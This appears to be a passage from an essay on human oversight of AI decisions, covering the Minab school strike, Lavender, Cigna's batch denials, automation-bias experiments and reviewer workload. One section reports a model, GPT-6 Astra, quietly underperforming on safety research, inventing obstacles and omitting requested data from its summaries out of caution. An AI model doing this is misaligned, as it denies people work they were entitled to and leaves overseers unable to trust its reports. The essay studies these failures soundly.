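The police officer in Davidovic's comparison is human, which creates a difficulty for her argument. Commanders have always relied on evidence that somebody else selected. A human intelligence section would also have had to reduce 200 leads to a handful, and a tired sergeant could have dropped the aid worker's message. The officer who gave the approval would have known just as little, and it would have been just as empty.

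Davidovic could answer that her minimum requires human judgement, but not necessarily from the person who approves the strike. If the sergeant dropped the message, a human's judgement still explains the strike. A court can ask him why he dropped it, and he knew when he sorted the leads that people might die if he was careless. This difference matters if the purpose of human control is responsibility or dignity.

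If the purpose is safety, it matters only whether sergeants or agents lose such messages more often. Nobody has published that comparison for language-model agents in targeting. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven, an earlier targeting AI, reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This does not show that staff would do better without Maven, since the number and kind of strikes also affect how many civilians die.

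The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about responsibility than as a claim that the approving officer has lost something she used to have. The variety of the filters also matters. Six analysts with different training may disagree about an odd message, and one of them may raise it in person, whereas six agents built on the same model may all overlook it for the same reason.

Davidovic thinks a ban on these uses is unrealistic. She wants governments to stop relying on human judgement as a main safeguard where it cannot work, and she calls a nominal sign-off in such cases "window-dressing". She proposes testing people and machines together, limiting how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and building some parts of the orchestrator so that no language model interprets them. For the warehouse, such a part could be a fixed rule that forwards any lead containing words like "family"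 or "shelter", whatever its score. It would forward the aid worker's message only if she had used one of those words.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, and Iranian authorities have given higher figures.

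The building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed, and the building got its own entrances and a sports field. The American targeting data did not reflect these changes. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

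The Pentagon has not released its full inquiry, so the details come from anonymous officials, who told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller errors rather than one catastrophic decision. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that some analysts had noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The order for a huge opening assault left little time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the civilian protection teams, which never reviewed the site.

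The officials also blamed an overreliance on AI. The most specific account, in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

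Sources who spoke to CNN gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, but people ignored them for "expediency". Staff may have waited for a warning that never came, dismissed the warnings they got, or both, if the accounts describe different people or different software. The unreleased report may settle this.

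The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of this shows an AI system chose the school or decided to attack it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. No published finding mentions a language-model agent discarding evidence about the school.

A UN fact-finding mission focused on the duty to verify targets, which Human Rights Watch (2026) had also raised soon after the strike. In September the mission, which is not a court, found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, because the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have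 said more to make its case convincing.

In October, Pentagon officials intended to hold back their own report on the school strike in Iran until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By late November the government had still not named the causes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which drew on The Atlantic.

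The analysts' remarks of 2019 are a real counterpart to the aid worker's message. People had the fact that should have stopped the strike, but it never reached those who approved the target because two databases weren't connected. That failure didn't require an agent. An agent that could search both databases might have found the remarks, since language models are good at reading scattered notes. It might also have accepted the label in the main database and repeated it as fact in a summary. The outcome depends largely on whether someone has told the agent to question the label, and some people at Central Command apparently assumed that Maven was already doing so.

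### When an agent leaves work undone

One possible remedy is to have agents report what they left out, but this works only if they report on their own work faithfully. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did not. While using Astra for AI safety research, the company's researchers had noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist, according to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* by the newsletter writer thezvi, which quotes the findings at length.

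OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden scoring list in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap between the versions.

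*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the gap of 6 percentage points fell only to 5 when OpenAI excluded open refusals, and to 4.7 when it also excluded runs in which the model decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. In one case, a researcher asked for a dataset that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

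OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically underperforming, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. In everyday use at the company, Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help without saying so in 0.25 per cent of safety requests, though the true rate may be higher. According to OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, those two successor models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

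OpenAI tested coding and research tasks, not targeting or triage. But choosing a target gives a cautious model at least as much reason for ethical doubt as safety research does. An agent with such a doubt might search a site less thoroughly and still give the officer a finished summary. If the summary reported no civilians, she could not tell whether the search had been thorough. Telling the agent to be careful might even make the problem worse, because the gap grew by half when OpenAI added such an instruction.

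## How well people judge AI recommendations

Even when an agent works thoroughly and reports honestly, a person still has to judge its recommendations. She may accept a wrong one or reject a right one, so she reduces errors only if she rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones.

Suppose AI agents make 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A human reviewer catches 10 of the wrong ones but also overturns 28 of the 950 correct ones. Errors rise from 50 to 68, made up of the 40 she missed and the 28 she introduced, even though she accepted 97 per cent of the correct recommendations and probably seems careful to her colleagues.

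Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so to break even she has to be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. She is only about 7 times as likely. If the AI were more accurate and only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, she would have to be 99 times as likely. A reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre system can therefore, with the same skill, worsen those of a good one.

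Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose the recommendations are for strikes. Acting on a wrong one kills four civilians on average, while rejecting a right one lets a rocket launcher escape and kill one person on average. Without the reviewer, the 50 wrong strikes kill 200 people. With her, 40 wrong strikes kill 160 people and 28 escaped launchers kill another 28, for a total of 188. Twelve fewer people die with her, even though there are 68 errors instead of 50. But if an escaped launcher killed two people on average, the total would be 216, and the army would do better without her.

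Rules like California's avoid part of this problem by requiring a clinician only for refusals. If the clinician overturns a correct refusal, the insurer loses money but nobody goes without treatment.

### How automation bias works

Automation bias is one reason reviewers catch so few errors. Checking a recommendation takes much more effort than accepting it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through everything they already have. The bias therefore takes effect before anyone weighs the advice. An officer who reads that the agents have detected no one in a farmyard has less reason to search the video herself.

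People sometimes act on a machine's wrong advice. In one study the article describes, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. People also sometimes overlook something because the machine did not flag it.

People are more biased toward accepting AI recommendations when the software has a good record, because their past checks have rarely found errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people also defer more when advice is harder to verify. The software's explanations do not consistently help people judge its advice, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

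A reviewer's job is to catch a machine's errors, even when the machine is right so often that deferring to it is a sensible habit. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automatic tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

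### Simulated decisions to use force

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to imagine directing an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its opinion, they chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and participants never learned who had been right.

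In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before the robot disagreed to 53.8 per cent afterwards. In the second experiment, conducted online, the 423 participants changed their identification in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. A plain machine that displayed its answer as text was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

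The figures make participants' changes of mind look more foolish than they were. Participants were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. That belief gave them good reason to switch, but they had no evidence for it, and the robot had even told them that it could be wrong. They showed some judgement, in that they were more likely to keep a correct answer than a wrong one and less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The task did not resemble real targeting, and Holbrook and colleagues want it repeated with soldiers and police.

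People also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, although its opinions were random and gave them no reason to be more confident.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study what sort of person relies on such advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side. They then saw advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and changed their answer in 23 per cent of rounds. This figure is not comparable with Holbrook's because it includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer, which must have been about half.

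People who knew least about AI changed their answer in about 20 per cent of rounds with AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. The differences are modest, and switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that were correct rose with background in AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. Those with more background seem to have been better at telling when to rely on the machine, which is a more useful finding for choosing reviewers.

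Participants also followed an aid more often when the researchers described it as extensively tested, even though it was no more accurate than the one described as still in testing. Telling army officers that a system has passed its tests may therefore make them less likely to notice when it fails.

People seem warier of moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants with a robot adviser often questioned whether it understood morality, and none reported following it blindly. These self-reports are weak evidence, because people do not always know what influenced them. But if officers resist moral advice from a machine and accept factual reports, agents will have the most influence when their advice looks like plain fact. In the warehouse example, the officer received five true leads and no moral advice.

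### Doctors and flawed advice

Experiments with doctors are useful because the participants are experts at the task. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. Real systems make far fewer errors than this simulated one, and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so the size of the effect of wrong suggestions may be quite different in practice.

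Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people who looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 out of 30 scans unremarkable, but only 7 out of 30 when the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Very experienced readers rated 19 out of 30 unremarkable either way. The groups were tiny, but both studies suggest that junior reviewers are the least able to correct an AI's mistakes.

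A missing warning can do as much damage as a wrong one. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the specialists' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it, even though they had the whole image in front of them. The test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors. The major in the launcher case would similarly have had to notice a motorcycle when the monitoring agent gave no warning.

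These studies involved images, but *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested advice in fluent prose. Its participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

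Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for their reasoning, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. They named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If it did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about twice as large as the averages show. The trial did not include doctors without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, so the training may have reduced the harm, though it did not prevent it.

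A randomised trial published in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, produced by three language models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without. Because they received both cues together, the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light does have a clear advantage over general training, since it shows doctors which advice to doubt.

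The same problems arise with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### When AI makes people better

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a process that used AI. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

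Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which address the worry that the AI might have made radiologists overlook dangerous tumours. Cancers that surfaced between screenings occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result established that screening with AI was not substantially worse. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared was the same in both groups.

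On the error condition, the new process caught more cancers without raising more false alarms. This is consistent with the eye-tracking study, because a radiologist may find fewer of the cancers that the AI misses and still find more overall if the AI misses few. MASAI cannot show how much the radiologists contributed, because no group relied on AI alone. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

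Sánchez suggests that AI helps in tasks like this because the radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, whereas checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He calls this a hypothesis, but it fits what is known about why people defer.

AI can also check the person. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that used an OpenAI model to check their notes and decisions during a visit and alert them to possible mistakes. They could ignore the alerts. Independent physicians later judged that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI took part in the study, and the benefit depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool. The order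 of work probably helped too. Clinicians had already examined the patient and formed a view, so an alert gave them a reason to reconsider rather than an answer to approve. Holbrook's participants had also formed a view first, but had only a fading memory to support it.

Google's g-AMIE is closer to a blended team. Its several agents interview the patient in writing, without giving individual medical advice, and then draft a summary, a diagnosis and a plan. A physician reviews and edits the draft and makes the decision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi et al., 2025) compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same restrictions, with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The agents took better histories and wrote better drafts than either human group, and the decisions made after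 physicians' review were also better.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the clinicians, who do not normally interview patients by text or withhold advice. But it shows that a physician can do well with a case that agents have prepared. The physician could read the conversation as well as the summary, whereas the major could not read the raw sensor data behind her summary.

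### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

The accuracy case for having a human reviewer is strongest if the reviewer and the AI together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that allowed this comparison. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

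The error condition explains this pattern. People who are better than the machine at a task can usually tell which of its answers to reject, while people who are worse often reject the wrong ones.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which fifty American doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model scored 92 per cent by itself. The trial did not establish why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have asked the model poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be the opposite of automation bias.

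Later work is more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, notes that a subsequent trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and that gains may be larger when doctors have had training in AI or when the software is part of a collaborative workflow. How much doctors benefit can therefore change. But the models in use in late 2026 are far stronger than those in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. If their pattern holds, reviewers can improve on the AI's accuracy in fewer and fewer tasks.

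A person who reasons less well than the machine can still correct it if she has information it lacks. In Goh's trial the doctors and the model read the same text, so the doctors had little to add except their reasoning. But a medic beside a casualty can feel that his skin is cold, and a commander may know of a prisoner exchange that is not in any agent's data. Many blended teams are designed so that the reviewer gets her facts from the agents she is reviewing, which removes this advantage.

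### Skill after routine use

Reviewers may also lose some of the skill they need to disagree with a machine. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer. In several randomised trials, doctors found more of these growths when AI highlighted them on the screen.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors at four Polish centres did without the AI after it had become routine. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, the most important type of growth, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they carried out without it.

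Zhou (2025) cautions in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study does not report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload might explain the drop.

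A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no difference between the first and last rates. Experienced doctors' rates barely changed. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

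Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that might reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss of skill may be real but wear off once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital worried about a power cut, but it is less reassuring for someone who reviews agents' work every day, because she needs her own judgement while she is still relying on them.

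AI may affect beginners differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. With so few doctors, individual talent could explain the difference, but good AI could plausibly teach a trainee where to look.

People may also pick up an AI's mistakes by working with it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of experiments from 2023, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They also applied its bias to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has spent a year working with agents that mistake farm machinery for launchers might start making the same mistake, and her independent check would then confirm their error.

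Armed forces do not appear to monitor closely how well people judge AI recommendations. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported in March 2026 that there was little evidence that the Pentagon tracked how AI tools affect their users' abilities. A former senior military official suggested that the urgency of deployment might be the reason.

### When several agents agree

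In almost all of these experiments, people got advice from only one source. A reviewer in a blended team may hear from several agents, and their agreement can be strong evidence that they are right, or no evidence at all.

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in 1,000 cases, so a reviewer whose screen shows "3 of 3 agree" can be more than 99 per cent sure of the answer. If the second and third agents simply repeat the first one's conclusion, the screen shows the same message every time, but the answer is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases.

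Agents can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because they may share a model or an outdated database. Using models from different companies only partly solves this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

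People are poorly prepared for this kind of agreement. Holbrook's participants became more confident when a single robot agreed with them, even though its recommendations were random. Several agents that agree might increase confidence further, although the experiment did not test this. Their agreement also deprives a reviewer of her most useful warning, because she could use disagreements to choose which of the day's recommendations to examine. She loses the same warning if an orchestrator settles conflicts before it writes the summary, even if the agents were independent.

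The 2026 trial with traffic lights is the best evidence that several models can help a reviewer. Three models rated another model's advice, and the doctors saw the result in each case as a reason to trust or doubt that advice. But the models judged written cases that included all the facts. If the facts had been out of date, as they were for the school in Minab, three models relying on the same database could all have shown a green light.

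## How many decisions one person can review

The doctors in the traffic-light trial had six cases to work through, but a reviewer in a blended team may receive six proposals in less than ten minutes. Agents can produce proposals much faster than a person can check them, and the reviewer's judgement helps only in the cases she has time to examine.

Robotics researchers have a formula for a similar problem, the number of robots one person can operate. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* calculates this number, called fan-out, by dividing activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot can go, on average, before it needs its operator again, and interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. An operator can therefore handle ten robots if each needs one minute of attention every ten minutes. In tests with simulated search robots, the benefit of adding more robots levelled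 off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), though the number depends heavily on the task.

*FleetScape* (2026), which describes a control system for fleets of inspection drones, reports measured operator times of about 5 seconds to relaunch a drone after charging, 38 seconds to steer one by hand after a warning, and 51 seconds to replan a route. Each drone needed an operator's attention about every 263 seconds. At these rates, one person can handle nine to twelve drones, depending on the mix of tasks.

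The simple formula overestimates how many vehicles one operator can handle because it leaves out waiting. A vehicle may have to wait while the operator deals with another one, or because she has not yet noticed or understood its problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added these delays to the calculation, and the predicted number of vehicles per operator fell by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the vehicles acted by themselves unless the operator objected, the number fell by 36 per cent. If the simple formula gives ten vehicles per operator, these reductions leave about six, or as few as three.

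### Eight agents and one reviewer

Suppose eight agents each send six proposals an hour, and a proper review takes three minutes. The 48 proposals require 144 minutes of review every hour, or 2.4 reviewers working without a break. The fan-out formula gives the same answer. Each agent needs three minutes of attention every ten minutes, so one reviewer can serve about 3.3 agents, and eight agents need 2.4 reviewers.

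In practice 2.4 reviewers would not be enough, because proposals do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and review times vary widely around an average of three minutes, standard queueing theory predicts that three reviewers would be busy 80 per cent of the time and a proposal would wait more than three minutes on average. With four reviewers, each would be busy 60 per cent of the time and the average wait would fall to about half a minute. The fourth reviewer might look idle to a manager, but with only three, the wait and review together would average more than six minutes, and the launcher in the farmyard was expected to leave within four.

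Average workload can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, estimated that one person supervising ten robots would be busy 9 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It warned that such averages do not limit how many robots might call for help at once.

A reviewer working alone can keep up by spending 75 seconds on each proposal instead of three minutes. If she takes three minutes, she finishes 20 an hour and the backlog grows by 28 every hour. A backlog of proposed strikes mostly means strikes don't happen, while a backlog in triage means casualties wait. In both settings she will be under pressure to speed up, and a log of her approvals would look the same if she did.

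### Lavender

The best-known allegation of hurried review concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. One source said he would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

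All six officers were anonymous, and one of them gave the figure of 20 seconds. Meyer (2024) noted in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify their accounts. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, sources who spoke to The Guardian described similar conditions. They said that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser approved it, but that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 their superiors constantly demanded more targets.

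In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. It describes claims that Lavender selects targets autonomously or that its use breaks international law as "completely false". According to the IDF, an analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment. In the statement, the IDF does not say how long any of these people spend on a target.

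Human Rights Watch (2024) found evidence that Lavender may be more than a database. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that rates how likely people are to belong to a militant group. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, but it could not document when and where the military used it.

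Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both accounts could be largely true. The military describes what the tools are for and what its procedures require, while the officers describe how people used the tools in the first weeks of the war. Elliott also notes that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second checks.

If the officers' figures are right, checking all 37,000 names took only about 206 hours of work. At an hour per name, 110 analysts working eight hours every day would have needed six weeks. An army at war could probably have found that many analysts, so the length of the checks depended largely on how many people commanders assigned and how soon they wanted targets. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it should not have been there, and checking that a target was male would have removed hardly any of the men among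 them.

Elliott made a similar calculation for the lawyers. Israel said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimated that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty to review them. He thought it implausible that they could review targets carefully at that pace. But his figures give each lawyer almost 17 minutes per target, which might be enough for a known launch site but not for an apartment block. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a published reply that not every target needs a lawyer's review, especially in large-scale combat. Elliott answered that many of the strikes were probably not urgent, because Israel had no troops in Gaza at that point.

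### A strike every 86 seconds

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That is the interval between strikes, not the time spent reviewing each target. If 30 teams had reviewed different targets at the same time, each would have had about 43 minutes per target.

Much of the work also took place before the war. Park explains in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that US forces worked from a long-standing target list. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, partly because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, and probably also because new targets take time to identify and validate. Orders for air strikes are typically prepared two days ahead, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*.

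Parallel work is less reassuring if software reduces the number of people doing it. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared a Maven targeting cell of about 20 people with one that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Suppose each cell had to process 1,000 targets in a day, with half its staff on duty at any time. The older cell would have had 24 hours of staff time for each target, and the newer one about 14 minutes. Much of the older cell's extra time probably went to routine tasks, such as copying data between systems. But the people doing those tasks also looked at the targets, and some might have noticed a mistake.

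RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that the degree of human oversight in the Iran campaign remains unclear. A longer review would not necessarily have saved the school in Minab. The site had been on file for years and needed a recent check against current images. When a force works from an old list, how recently a target was properly reviewed may matter more than how long the review took.

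### 1.2 seconds per denial

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PxDx that checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that in two months of 2022 Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

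Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company also stressed that patients had already received the care, so the reviews decided only who paid. The typical test cost a few hundred dollars. Nobody's life depended on most of these decisions, but they show how little work a required signature can involve.

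At three minutes each, the doctor's 121,000 denials would have taken about 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. At 1.2 seconds each, they took 40 hours. No doctor could have considered each case individually at that speed, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said nobody intended that doctors would. He said requiring doctors to review each denial would have meant hiring many more of them. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims had been cheaper than denying them.

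On this account, Cigna made its important decisions when it chose what to put on the list. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage, and estimated that this would cause 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. Whoever made that decision presumably spent far more than 1.2 seconds on it. But that person knew nothing about the individual patients, and the doctor who signed the denials did not look at them.

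Doctors can also face pressure in cases they do review individually. Angry Bear's *Click and close* quotes ProPublica's account of Debby Day, a doctor at Cigna who said her bosses warned her to work faster or risk losing her job. The company measured its reviewers' output on dashboards. An insurer that counts finished cases but does not check for wrong denials gives its doctors a reason to agree with whatever is on the screen.

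### What experienced users stop approving

Programmers provide the best data on what people do when agents ask for approval all day. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people use Claude Code, its programming agent, which long asked users by default to approve each action. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 per cent, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent.

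Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something needs correcting. The company acknowledged, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the change may be people adjusting the settings to their taste. More frequent interruptions are not necessarily better ones, and experienced users may set harder tasks that go wrong more often.

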